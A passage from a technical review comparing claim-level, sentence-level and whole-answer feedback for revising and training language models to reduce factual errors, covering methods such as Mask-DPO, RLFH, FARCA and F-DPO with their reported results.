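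The detector did help GPT-4 leave good summaries alone. About 57% of the interview summaries were correct to begin with, but GPT-4 changed 92% of them when it criticised every sentence, compared with 49% when it used the detector. GPT-4's ratings rarely fell after the extra edits, but they measured only agreement with the document, so a summary that loses a true claim can keep a perfect rating.

The translation experiment shows that unnecessary editing can make translations worse. When PaLM 2 tried to improve every German translation from 2022, including those with no known errors, the average score fell from 83.1 to 78.9. The same request raised the score by 0.1 when it was limited to translations with known errors. Coarse feedback that correctly identifies which answers need no work can therefore be more useful than detailed feedback on the others.

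The last two columns of the table are the best comparison for the effect of detail itself, because the same detector chose the summaries and the same model revised them, but only one version included a critique. With GPT-4, the critique raised the gain by 0.06 on the interviews and lowered it by 0.06 on UltraChat.

The results are very different when MiniCheck judges the revisions. On UltraChat, the share of summaries that passed MiniCheck rose by 5.5 percentage points with a general request and by 22.8 points with the critique. But MiniCheck had also flagged the sentences for the critic, so a reviser that fixes those sentences will score well on MiniCheck. GPT-4's ratings depend less on the flags, although GPT-4 was rating its own revisions.

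The revisers mostly followed the critiques. In a hand check of 50 interview summaries for each model, GPT-4 made 92% of the suggested corrections, the fine-tuned Llama 3 model 96% and the Llama 2 model 69%. Llama 2's lower rate may partly explain its weaker results.

### Feedback on missing information

Sachdeva and colleagues compared general and sentence-level feedback on long answers, which is closer to the setting of this argument, but their feedback is about missing information rather than false claims.

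They chose omissions because the experts who annotated HaluQuestQA found that answers by people and by GPT-4 both did well on truth and relevance but poorly on completeness and references. The experts marked about 1,800 errors of five kinds: false assumptions in the question, false statements, irrelevant material, missing information and unhelpful references or examples. Of the false statements, 42% were phrases within a sentence, 45% were whole sentences and 13% were longer.

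Their feedback model gives a reason whenever it labels a sentence incomplete. In about 20% of test cases, those reasons included invented web references. To reduce this, the researchers generated 20 critiques of each answer and kept the one that most closely matched the others, first in its labels and then in its wording. This roughly halved the number of such cases.

A reviser then received a plain request to improve the answer, generic feedback asking for a more complete and accurate answer, or the sentence-level critique. The table gives the percentage of answers in which TIGERScore, an error-finding model unrelated to the TIGER system, still detected an error. ELI5 is a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

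| Questions and reviser | Original | Plain request | Generic feedback | Sentence-level feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Llama 2 13B | 34.8 | 20.9 | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| ASQA, Llama 3 8B | 34.8 | 30.1 | 20.9 | 10.2 |
| ASQA, Mistral 7B | 34.8 | 13.5 | 15.9 | 10.7 |
| ELI5, Llama 2 13B | 22.9 | 10.1 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| ELI5, Llama 3 8B | 22.9 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| ELI5, Mistral 7B | 22.9 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
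| HaluQuestQA, Llama 2 13B | 19.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| HaluQuestQA, Llama 3 8B | 19.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| HaluQuestQA, Mistral 7B | 19.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

On ASQA and ELI5, three small, old models all left the fewest errors when they revised answers using sentence-level feedback. Its advantage over generic feedback ranged from less than a point to nearly 11 points.

On HaluQuestQA, generic feedback did better than sentence-level feedback with two of the three revisers. It also matched or beat feedback written by human experts, which left errors in 2.0% to 2.6% of answers. These gaps mean very little, because the test set has only about 51 answers, so a single answer changes the error rate by about two percentage points. With Llama 2, the difference between expert and generic feedback averages two-thirds of an answer per run.

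The gains on the larger datasets probably don't come from knowing where the problem is, because the feedback model usually failed to pick exactly the right sentences. The reasons it gave may help more. A comment that an answer never explains some concept gives the reviser a topic to add, which generic feedback doesn't. The experiment therefore varied the content of the feedback as well as its detail, and the extra content came from a second model trained partly on experts' comments.

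People preferred the refined answers to the originals in 60% of comparisons on ASQA, 92% on HaluQuestQA and 100% on ELI5. These preferences support refinement, but they can't show whether detailed feedback was better than generic feedback, because people didn't compare these answers with ones refined using generic feedback.

### Flagged sentences and flagged facts

*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison closest to claim-level refinement. GPT-4o corrected 238 biographies written by GPT-3, given either no flags, a list of suspicious sentences or a list of suspicious facts. Each fact was a triple, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure).

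To find suspicious facts, the method uses 20 other biographies of the same person, also by GPT-3. Llama-3.1-70B judges whether each one supports the fact. If $\Psi(f,s)$ is 0 when biography $s$ supports fact $f$ and 1 when it doesn't, the fact's score is the average over the $N$ biographies with a valid verdict:

$$H(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\Psi(f,s).$$

A score above 0.3 counted as suspicious. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that works similarly on whole sentences, identified the suspicious sentences using a threshold of 0.75.

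A sentence in one biography wrongly describes the Bosnian footballer Kenan Hasagić, a goalkeeper born in February 1980, as a midfielder born in April 1988. SelfCheckGPT gave the whole sentence the worst possible score, 1.0, although some of its claims were true. The fact-level method gave 1.0 to his birth date, 0.55 to his position, 0.2 to his profession and 0 to his nationality. A reviser can use these scores to identify "Bosnian" and "professional footballer" as details to keep.

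GPT-4o then judged the corrected sentences against the person's real Wikipedia biography.

| Feedback to the reviser | True sentences | Not true | Correction refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 74% | 4% |
| Suspicious sentences | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Suspicious facts | 31% | 64% | 5% |

With a sample of about 1,900 sentences, the six-point advantage of flagging facts over flagging sentences is probably real, but the two-point advantage of flagging sentences over flagging nothing could be chance. Most sentences were still false even after the best correction. The reviser had no evidence and had to rely on its memory of people who are often obscure.

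The two lists of flags came from different methods, so the experiment didn't vary detail alone. The quality of the methods probably doesn't explain the result, because SelfCheckGPT was slightly better at detecting false sentences in this dataset. But Sawczyn and colleagues chose both thresholds using the same biographies they used to test the corrections. A cleaner experiment would give one copy of the reviser the flagged facts and another copy only the sentences that contain them.

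A separate test of the flags suggests why flagging individual facts worked better. GPT-4o used Wikipedia to label 5,488 facts as true or false. The researchers compared these labels with the fact-level flags and with SelfCheckGPT's sentence scores, giving each fact the score of its sentence.

| | False facts caught | True facts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for facts | 95% | 47% |
| Scores for sentences | 95% | 68% |

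Both methods caught nearly all the false facts, but the sentence scores flagged many more true ones than the finer flags did, because each score applied one verdict to every part of a sentence.

A false-alarm rate of 47% is still very high. It did limited harm here because 73% of the original sentences contained an error, so most flags were correct anyway. If only 5% of claims were false, as in many answers by recent models, about one flag in ten would be correct. An improvement on GPT-3's biographies therefore may not carry over to drafts with fewer errors.

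Flagging facts also takes many model calls. An average biography had eight sentences and 23 facts, so the method needs about 470 calls, compared with 160 for checking whole sentences. Neither figure includes writing the 20 extra biographies.

### Tests with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated these four experiments with a leading model from 2026, but several newer studies compare feedback at different levels of detail, mostly on other tasks.

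The most relevant experiment is Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test with planted errors, which also varied how much the simulated user revealed about the error. The user gave the correct information, named the problem without correcting it, or just replied that the answer was wrong. Apart from the planted error, each answer was unchanged, so it is a good example of the mixed answers in step 1.

Averaged over four groups of test cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 81.7% of the errors with no feedback, 84.9% when a simulated user said only that the answer was wrong, and 90.9% when the user named the problem. In one group, saying only that the answer was wrong lowered the rate from 84.8% to 79.6%, while naming the problem raised it to 91.1%. This is good evidence that a capable model benefits from knowing where an error is, even without being given the correction. However, the simulated user always knew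 the error, and a verifier that sometimes names the wrong claim would help less.

*GraphInstruct* (2026) found a smaller effect in a well-controlled test. In this benchmark, models must produce graphs, meaning networks of points and links, that satisfy given constraints. GPT-4o-mini, by then an old model, had three rounds to get each graph right, and only the feedback varied. A pass/fail verdict raised the quality score by 0.046 compared with retrying without any check. Naming the category of the failed constraint added 0.008, and giving the exact constraint with the expected and actual values added another 0.008.

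The paper concludes that the level of detail in the feedback matters most, but a verdict with no details produced 75% of the total gain. Part of this may come from keeping graphs that have already passed, which a system can't do without a check. Once a model is told that something is wrong, it can also recheck a graph against the written constraints, which it can't do with an uncertain date.

*HalluScope* (2026) tested answers about images. Qwen3-VL-8B started with an accuracy of 68.8%, and the table shows where it ended after four rounds.

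| Feedback | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The answer may be wrong | 76.8% |
| Wrong passages marked, with instructions | 77.6% |
| Wrong passages marked, with the kind of error | 79.4% |
| The paper's own diagnosis system | 81.2% |

Here too, general feedback accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement, and marking which passages are wrong adds less than a point. But when the same model described images in a different test, general feedback raised the hallucination rate from 54.2 to 64.4, whereas the diagnosis system lowered it. General feedback may have done harm here because, unlike a question, an open description has no definite answer to reconsider and leaves the model room to invent more.

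Sorting feedback by type of error dates back to *MAF* (Nathani, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It used a separate critic for each type, such as missing steps or repetition, because a single prompt listing every type produced good feedback on only the first few. The paper reports relative gains of up to 20% in mathematics and 18% in logical reasoning. Some of the critics were tools such as a code interpreter, so the gains don't measure the effect of detailed feedback alone.

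Programming experiments offer more evidence that locating the error helps the reviser. *FLARE* (2026) describes a system that predicts which line of a faulty program is wrong. When the reviser already had the results of running the program, also giving it the predicted line raised the share of solved problems from 50.3% to 54.9% on one benchmark and from 53.8% to 58.5% on another. With ten candidate repairs, the gains were 6.9 and 10.2 points. The prediction came from a separate predictor, so it gave the reviser information that the program's output had not provided.

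*Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026) compared kinds of feedback on database queries written by GPT-4o. With feedback that did little more than mark the query right or wrong, accuracy was 61.0% on one benchmark and 90.7% on another. Feedback that pointed to the faulty part improved both results but increased the average number of steps from 2.3 to 3.1.

Longer feedback can be less useful. *MoMHa* (2026) describes a system in which a model uses feedback from earlier runs to improve the software around other models. On a text-classification task, the best accuracy was 41.0% when the feedback contained only scores, 34.9% when it also contained a written summary, and 57.0% when it contained full records of the runs. The suggested reason is that the summary hid which step had failed. A critic could lose similar detail by turning eight claim labels into a paragraph about the answer's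 general accuracy.

### What each study varied and found

| Study | Task and reviser | Feedback compared | Result | Was detail the only difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Translation, PaLM 2 | Pass/fail or located errors | Located errors 0.4 to 1.2 points better | Yes |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Summaries, GPT-4 | General request or critique, both after a detector | Critique 0.06 better on one dataset, 0.06 worse on the other | No, the critic also supplied reasons and fixes |
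| Wadhwa and colleagues | Interview summaries, Llama 3 8B | Location alone or with a reason and fix | Gains of 0.19 and 0.39 on a five-point scale | Nearly, but the critics were trained separately |
| Sachdeva and colleagues | Long answers, three small models | Generic or sentence-level feedback on omissions | 0.8 to 10.8 points fewer faulty answers on ASQA and ELI5; unclear on HaluQuestQA | No, a trained model supplied extra content |
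| Sawczyn and colleagues | Biographies, GPT-4o | Suspicious sentences or suspicious facts | 25% and 31% of sentences true | No, the flags came from different methods |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | "Wrong" or the problem named | 84.9% and 90.9% of errors fixed | Yes |
| *GraphInstruct* | Graphs, GPT-4o-mini | Pass/fail or exact failed constraint | Exact feedback about 0.016 better | Yes |
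| *HalluScope* | Answers about images, Qwen3-VL-8B | General warning or marked passages | 76.8% and 77.6% accuracy | No, marked passages came with instructions |
| *FLARE* | Programs | Test results alone or with the suspicious line | 4.6 and 4.7 points better with one candidate | No, a separate predictor supplied the line |
| *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* | Database queries, GPT-4o | Right/wrong or faulty part named | Naming the part was better on both benchmarks | Mostly, though the number of steps also changed |
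| *MoMHa* | Software around models | Scores, scores with a summary, or full records | 41.0%, 34.9% and 57.0% accuracy | Yes, but a summary is longer without being more precise |

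## Claim-level feedback in training

Training uses a verdict on an answer to make a small change to the model's weights. A reviser given a verdict on the whole answer can still leave the true claims alone, but training on that verdict usually raises or lowers the probability of the true and false claims together. The change also lasts, so a mistaken verdict can affect the model's later answers to other questions.

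### One verdict on a mixed answer

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the better one. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used form, training raises the probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ and lowers that of the rejected answer $y_l$. If $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before training, the log ratio

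$$\rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

measures how much more likely training has made answer $y$ to question $x$. DPO minimises the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can drift from the frozen copy.

Reward-based training uses scores instead of pairs. A program or another model scores each answer the model writes, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One common method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. The difference, adjusted for how much the scores vary, is the answer's advantage. GRPO assigns that same advantage to every token in the answer.

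Suppose a model writes the Curie answer from earlier and also this one:

> Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867. She won only one Nobel Prize. Her daughter Irène also won a Nobel Prize, in chemistry. Curie died in 1934.

Four of the new answer's six claims are true, so its fact score is 0.67. The original answer scores 0.75 and is therefore preferred, but the new answer is right about both facts the original gets wrong. DPO on this pair therefore makes the incorrect "1944" and "physics" more likely, and the correct "1934" and "chemistry" less likely.

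This happens because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum over the sentences $s_1, \dots, s_N$:

$$\rho(y_w) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i|x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i|x, s_{<i})}.$$

Training increases the whole sum, including the terms for false sentences. This effect cancels out only for opening text that is identical in both answers.

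GRPO has the same problem. If the Curie answer scores above its group's average, all eight claims get a positive advantage, including the two false ones. If it scores below the average, the six true claims get a penalty.

### Mask-DPO

In March 2025, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, proposed leaving the misleading sentences out of the sum. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
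2. ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect hallucinations, labels each sentence as correct or incorrect.
3. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the lowest share the rejected one.
4. Training ignores the incorrect sentences in the preferred answer and the correct sentences in the rejected one.

If $a_i = 0$ marks a correct sentence and $a_i = 1$ an incorrect one, the two sums become

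$$\mathcal{M}_w = \sum_{i:\,a_i=0} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i|x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i|x,s_{<i})}, \qquad \mathcal{M}_l = \sum_{j:\,a_j=1} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_j|x,s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j|x,s_{<j})},$$

where the first runs over the preferred answer and the second over the rejected one. The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta \mathcal{M}_w - \beta \mathcal{M}_l)$.

On the Curie pair, this stops training from making "1944" more likely and "1934" less likely. It doesn't make "1944" less likely, which would require a rejected answer with that date. Sentence labels are also still too coarse sometimes. For example, training would penalise all of "Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867", although the year is right.

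Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 others. The table compares the original model with models trained on the same pairs with and without the mask. The last two columns give average counts per answer, measured by FActScore.

| Training | Score by ANAH-v2 | Score by FActScore | True facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% | 5.95 | 21.29 |
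| Ordinary DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% | 5.71 | 18.98 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 5.90 | 18.59 |

FActScore is the fairer measure because ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data. By either measure, ordinary DPO produced about two-thirds of the total gain. Compared with ordinary DPO, the mask removed another 0.4 false facts per answer and kept 0.2 more true ones. This benefit is consistent with the argument but small in absolute terms.

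The choice of labeller may matter as much as the mask. FactTune, an earlier method that also uses ordinary DPO but ranks answers with FActScore, reached 56.8% on the ANAH-v2 measure. Ordinary DPO with ANAH-v2's labels reached 68.4%. This difference is larger than the one the mask made, but ANAH-v2 was again used both to provide the training labels and to score the results.

On biographies, which were not part of the training data, Mask-DPO raised the FActScore from 30.3% to 39.4%. False facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but true facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune scored nearly as high, at 38.0%, and kept 15.9 true facts. Gu and colleagues give no biography result for ordinary DPO with the ANAH-v2 labels, so the mask's contribution there is unknown.

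### How earlier errors shape what the model learns

The mask removes a false sentence from the sum, but the sentence stays in the context for later sentences. If a preferred answer contains the false sentence about Irène's prize and then a true one about Curie's death, Mask-DPO trains the model to write the true sentence after the false one.

Peng, Yang and colleagues objected in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (July 2025) that masking ignores this effect. Their system, SENTINEL, trains models that describe pictures. It samples several possible next sentences and uses two object detectors to check whether the objects they mention are in the picture. It then pairs a sentence without invented objects, as the preferred example, with one that contains them, as the rejected example. Finally, it adds a correct sentence to the description and repeats the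 process.

The two sentences in each pair follow the same text, so that text cancels out of the DPO loss. In the Curie answer, the pair might be "Her daughter Irène also won a Nobel Prize, in chemistry" and the same sentence with "physics" instead, both following the three true sentences that open the answer. Training on this pair would mostly change the probability of the one fact that differs.

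To test the effect of the earlier text, the researchers trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B with three versions of it, none of which counted towards the loss. Before training, 52.7% of the model's descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't there. After training, the figure was 4.3% if the earlier text had no hallucinations, 8.6% if it was what the model would normally write, and 14.3% if it contained hallucinations.

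This is good evidence that ignored text still affects learning, but the objection rests on this test, not a trial of Mask-DPO itself. Training removed 73% of the faulty descriptions even with hallucinations in the earlier text. Mask-DPO also chooses the answer with the highest share of correct sentences as its preferred one, which should limit errors in the context.

Peng and colleagues also trained the model with ordinary DPO on the same number of pairs of whole descriptions. The rate was 10.1%, compared with 4.3% for sentence pairs. The two sets of pairs differed in more than length, so the gap isn't due to detail alone.

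### Rewards for separate sentences and claims

Reward-based training can give each part of an answer its own reward. An early example is Fine-Grained RLHF, which Wu, Hu and colleagues applied to long answers in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). They trained one reward model to score parts of sentences for relevance, another to score whole sentences for truth, and a third to score the whole answer for completeness.

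Their experiment on toxic language is the clearest test of where to place a reward. If $T$ is a toxicity score between 0 and 1, the whole-answer version gave GPT-2 a reward of $1 - T(y)$ at the end of its text. The sentence version rewarded sentence $j$ by

$$T(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - T(y_1, \dots, y_j),$$

which is negative if the sentence made the text more toxic. These rewards add up to $-T(y)$ plus a constant, so both versions gave the same text essentially the same total and differed only in where they placed it. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards, and it also fell faster during training. GPT-2 is a very old model and the task isn't about truth, but few later experiments isolate location this well.

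Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, extended the idea to separate claims. In their method, RLFH, the model in training splits its own answer into claims and checks each against retrieved documents. It gives each claim one of five labels, from correct to wrong, and rates how informative the claim is on a scale from 1 to 5. The reward for truth is

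$$r_{\text{truth}} = \alpha\, f(k_{\text{truth}})\,|g(k_{\text{info}})|,$$

where $f$ turns the label into a positive or negative number, $g$ converts the rating into a weight, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. The method finds the words in the answer that match the claim and places the reward on the last of them. In the Curie answer, the penalty for the wrong year of death would fall on "1944". A separate reward for informative sentences discourages the model from avoiding errors by writing very little.

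The researchers also trained versions with the same kind of feedback combined into one reward per sentence or per answer. The table gives the average FActScore over three test sets, then details for biographies.

| Model and reward | Average score | True facts per biography | False facts per biography | Biography requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 0.638 | 20.9 | 23.1 | 73% |
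| One reward per answer | 0.651 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 65% |
| One per sentence | 0.655 | 19.7 | 18.4 | 64% |
| One per claim | 0.668 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 0.639 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 84% |
| One reward per answer | 0.647 | 15.9 | 9.3 | 88% |
| One per sentence | 0.669 | 17.1 | 10.8 | 92% |
| One per claim | 0.686 | 17.3 | 11.0 | 79% |

Claim rewards gave the highest average for both models. This is the most direct evidence for claim-level feedback in factual training, though the results were published without margins of error and some of the gaps are small.

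The two models improved in different ways. Qwen became more cautious as the rewards became finer-grained, stating fewer true and false facts and declining more requests. For Llama, a single reward for the whole answer removed the most false facts but also the most true ones, while claim-level rewards kept nearly all the true ones. Llama's result fits the argument that penalizing a whole answer also penalizes its true claims.

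Claim-level feedback can lose its advantage when the labels are poor. When Wen and colleagues used a weaker model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, to judge Qwen's claims, the average score rose only to 0.643, below the 0.651 that Qwen reached with one reward per answer and its own judgments.

### FARCA: giving less weight to unreliable verdicts

*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) addresses both where the reward is applied and the verifier's mistakes. It covers models that reason in writing before they answer. If GRPO rewards only a correct final answer, it also reinforces any false claims in the reasoning that led to it.

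The system uses GPT-4o to split the reasoning into claims and find the tokens each claim came from. A smaller model then scores how well the evidence supports each claim, and the system rescales this score to a number $r$ between −1 (unsupported) and 1 (supported).

To estimate whether a verdict is reliable, the system removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and repeats the check. A verdict that really depends on the evidence should change. If $\Delta$ is the size of the change, the weight of the verdict is

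$$w = \sigma\left(\frac{\Delta - \mu}{\tau}\right),$$

with $\mu = 0.16$ and $\tau = 0.2$. The tokens of the claim then get the advantage

$$\bar{A} = (1-w)A + w\,r\,|A|,$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the whole answer.

Suppose an answer that says "Curie died in 1944" has an advantage of 1, and the verifier gives that claim a score of −0.9. If removing the sentence with the correct date from the evidence changes the score by 0.9, the weight is 0.98 and the claim's advantage becomes −0.85. Training then makes the claim less likely while still reinforcing the rest of the answer. If the score changes by only 0.02, the weight is 0.33 and the claim's advantage stays positive, at 0.37. The lower weight limits the harm when a verifier rejects a true claim merely because the evidence doesn't mention it. In training, the system reversed the sign of the advantage for 10.7% of the passages that contained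 claims.

The next table gives average scores on four tests of factual question answering. The first three rows after the original models use coarser signals.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Rewards for the final answer and format only | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| KnowRL, with one factual reward for all the reasoning | 22.7 | 18.0 |
| FSPO, with factual signals for each reasoning step | 20.0 | 16.2 |
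| FARCA | 25.4 | 20.6 |

Rewarding only the final answer and its format produced about two-thirds of FARCA's gain. This reward also matched or beat KnowRL and FSPO on average, so adding factual feedback doesn't always help.

FARCA's lead over the other methods probably has more than one cause. With Qwen, it also scored 63.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 53.2% for training on final answers and format alone, even though its training gave no factual rewards on mathematics problems. Its ablation gives better evidence of how much it matters where feedback is applied. When Xie and colleagues averaged the claim signals within each sentence and applied the average to every token in that sentence, the average factual score fell from 25.4 to 24.4. Treating every verdict as fully reliable had almost the same effect. The tests grade answers to questions, so they don't measure how many true claims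 remain in long texts.

### Learning from many whole-answer scores

The case for claim labels is weaker in training than in rewriting. A reviser has only one answer and its score, but a model in training can write about Marie Curie hundreds of times. If answers that date her death to 1944 score lower on average than answers that date it to 1934, training will gradually favour the right year, even though no single score identifies it.

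To see how many answers this takes, suppose that each one has eight claims, and that each claim is true with probability 0.75, independently of the others. Getting the year wrong lowers the fact score by 0.125 on average, while the other seven claims make it vary with a standard deviation of about 0.14. With 21 answers, about half with each year, the expected difference is twice its standard error. For $n$ claims with a probability $p$ of being true, the number of answers needed is about

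$$16(n-1)\,p(1-p).$$

For a biography with 40 claims, that is 117 answers. One answer would be enough if the claim itself had a correct label.

A pass/fail verdict can be much less useful than a score. If a single false claim makes an answer fail, a 40-claim biography with the right year passes only about once in 75,000 attempts. Averaging whole-answer scores also can't separate two claims that always occur together. If the model writes "physics" every time it writes "1944", there is no way to tell from the scores which one is wrong.

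In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how training assigns credit to parts of an output, Chenchen Zhang (2026) calls giving every token the same advantage crude but workable for shorter outputs. A biography of a few hundred words counts as short here, since solutions to hard mathematics problems can exceed 10,000 tokens.

### The theory of outcome and process supervision

Researchers call feedback on the final result outcome supervision and feedback on each step process supervision. Process supervision has worked well in mathematics. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes an experiment in which people checked each reasoning step to train a model that judges solutions. Training on these checks improved performance by about 8% compared with training on final answers.

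Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether outcome supervision must be worse. They start with a set of recorded outputs $\tau$, each with a total reward $R$ but no rewards for its steps. From a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions, they choose the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals:

$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \left(r(\tau) - R\right)^2.$$

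For factual answers, this would mean estimating the value of each claim from the scores of many answers that contain different combinations of claims.

They then bound the error of these estimates. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average reward of a model $\pi$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average that the estimated rewards predict. With $n$ recorded outputs of $H$ steps each, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a constant factor:

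$$|J_{\hat{r}}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The coverage term $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes a step in a given situation and how often the recorded outputs contain that step there. The error shrinks as $n$ grows, so totals alone can eventually replace step rewards. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

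Those factors can still be large. To keep the bound constant, $n$ must grow in proportion to $H^3$, so going from 8 steps to 40 requires 125 times as many outputs. This is an upper limit, and the real requirement may be much lower, as in the Curie calculation.

The result also depends on assumptions that factual training may not meet. The total must be the exact sum of the step rewards, which is true of a fact score if the number of claims is fixed, but not of a strict pass/fail verdict. The set $\mathcal{R}$ must contain the true reward function, so at least one candidate must assign every claim the correct reward. The recorded outputs must also cover the steps that the trained model will take, because outputs that never include "1934" provide no evidence in its favour.

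Coverage is especially hard to achieve for text. The theorem's main advance is to require coverage only of single steps, which can be exponentially easier than coverage of whole outputs. But in language models, researchers usually define the situation at each step as all the text so far. The last step then identifies the entire answer, so the two kinds of coverage become the same. Process supervision faces the same difficulty, so its comparison with outcome supervision still holds, but both may need a lot of data.

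The theorem is also compatible with the results of RLFH. Jia and colleagues analyse a procedure that estimates step rewards from whole-answer scores and then trains on those estimates. Ordinary GRPO skips the estimate and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The theorem therefore suggests that detailed labels may be unnecessary, but it doesn't show that training directly on whole-answer scores works as well in practice.

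### One factuality label per answer

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, tested a much simpler signal in January 2026. In their method, F-DPO, GPT-4o-mini labels each answer in a preference pair as factual ($h = 0$) or hallucinated ($h = 1$). If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. It then changes the DPO loss to

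$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\right),$$

where $m$ is the difference between the two log ratios in ordinary DPO and $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated, and 0 otherwise. A large $\lambda$ keeps up the pressure until the model strongly favours the factual answer.

The experiments covered seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. F-DPO gave a lower hallucination rate than ordinary DPO for all seven and a lower rate than the original model for six. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 42.4% originally, 30.2% after ordinary DPO and 8.4% after F-DPO. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, whose rate rose from 9.8% originally to 11.6% after F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini also graded these results, so the models may have partly learned its standards. But Qwen2.5-14B also improved on TruthfulQA, from 50.0% to 58.5% on questions with a single correct option.

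This shows that one label per answer can help a great deal. It doesn't show that finer labels are unnecessary, because the ordinary DPO in this experiment used general preferences with no factual labels. Ordinary DPO was a stronger baseline in the Mask-DPO experiment because it used pairs ranked by factuality.

The training data may also have made the errors easy to locate. Some of the hallucinated answers came from a model asked to insert plausible false claims into correct answers. If the rest of the wording stayed nearly the same, much of the shared text would have cancelled out, leaving the inserted claims as the main difference between the two versions.

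F-DPO has more difficulty with answers that mix true and false claims. If both answers in a pair are labelled "hallucinated", F-DPO follows the original preference, even if that preference favours the answer with more false claims. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that a binary label cannot represent partly correct answers.

### Direct comparisons

In the tests of Mask-DPO, RLFH and FARCA that kept the rest of the method the same, claim or sentence signals did better than coarser ones. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (October 2026) suggests that the benefit isn't limited to facts. Zhai, Wang and colleagues trained models to write database queries with separate rewards for format, for running without errors and for returning the right result. Concentrating each reward on the tokens it concerned, without changing the total, raised average accuracy from 67.3% to 68.6% for a model with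 3 billion parameters and from 71.6% to 73.2% for one with 7 billion. The first gain is smaller than the variation between runs of the baseline, but the second is well above it.

F-DPO's experiments compare it with the original models and ordinary DPO, but not with Mask-DPO or RLFH. FARCA's experiments don't compare it with those two methods either. The paper that proves the theorem about outcome supervision doesn't test it on factual answers. The models trained with Mask-DPO, RLFH, FARCA and F-DPO had at most 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in leading models is unknown.

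A fair comparison would also have to account for the number of model calls each method uses. A binary judge like the one in F-DPO can label an answer in one call, while splitting an eight-claim answer and checking each claim takes about nine. With the same number of calls, developers could label about nine times as many whole answers, but nobody seems to have tested whether that makes a model more accurate than checking fewer answers claim by claim.
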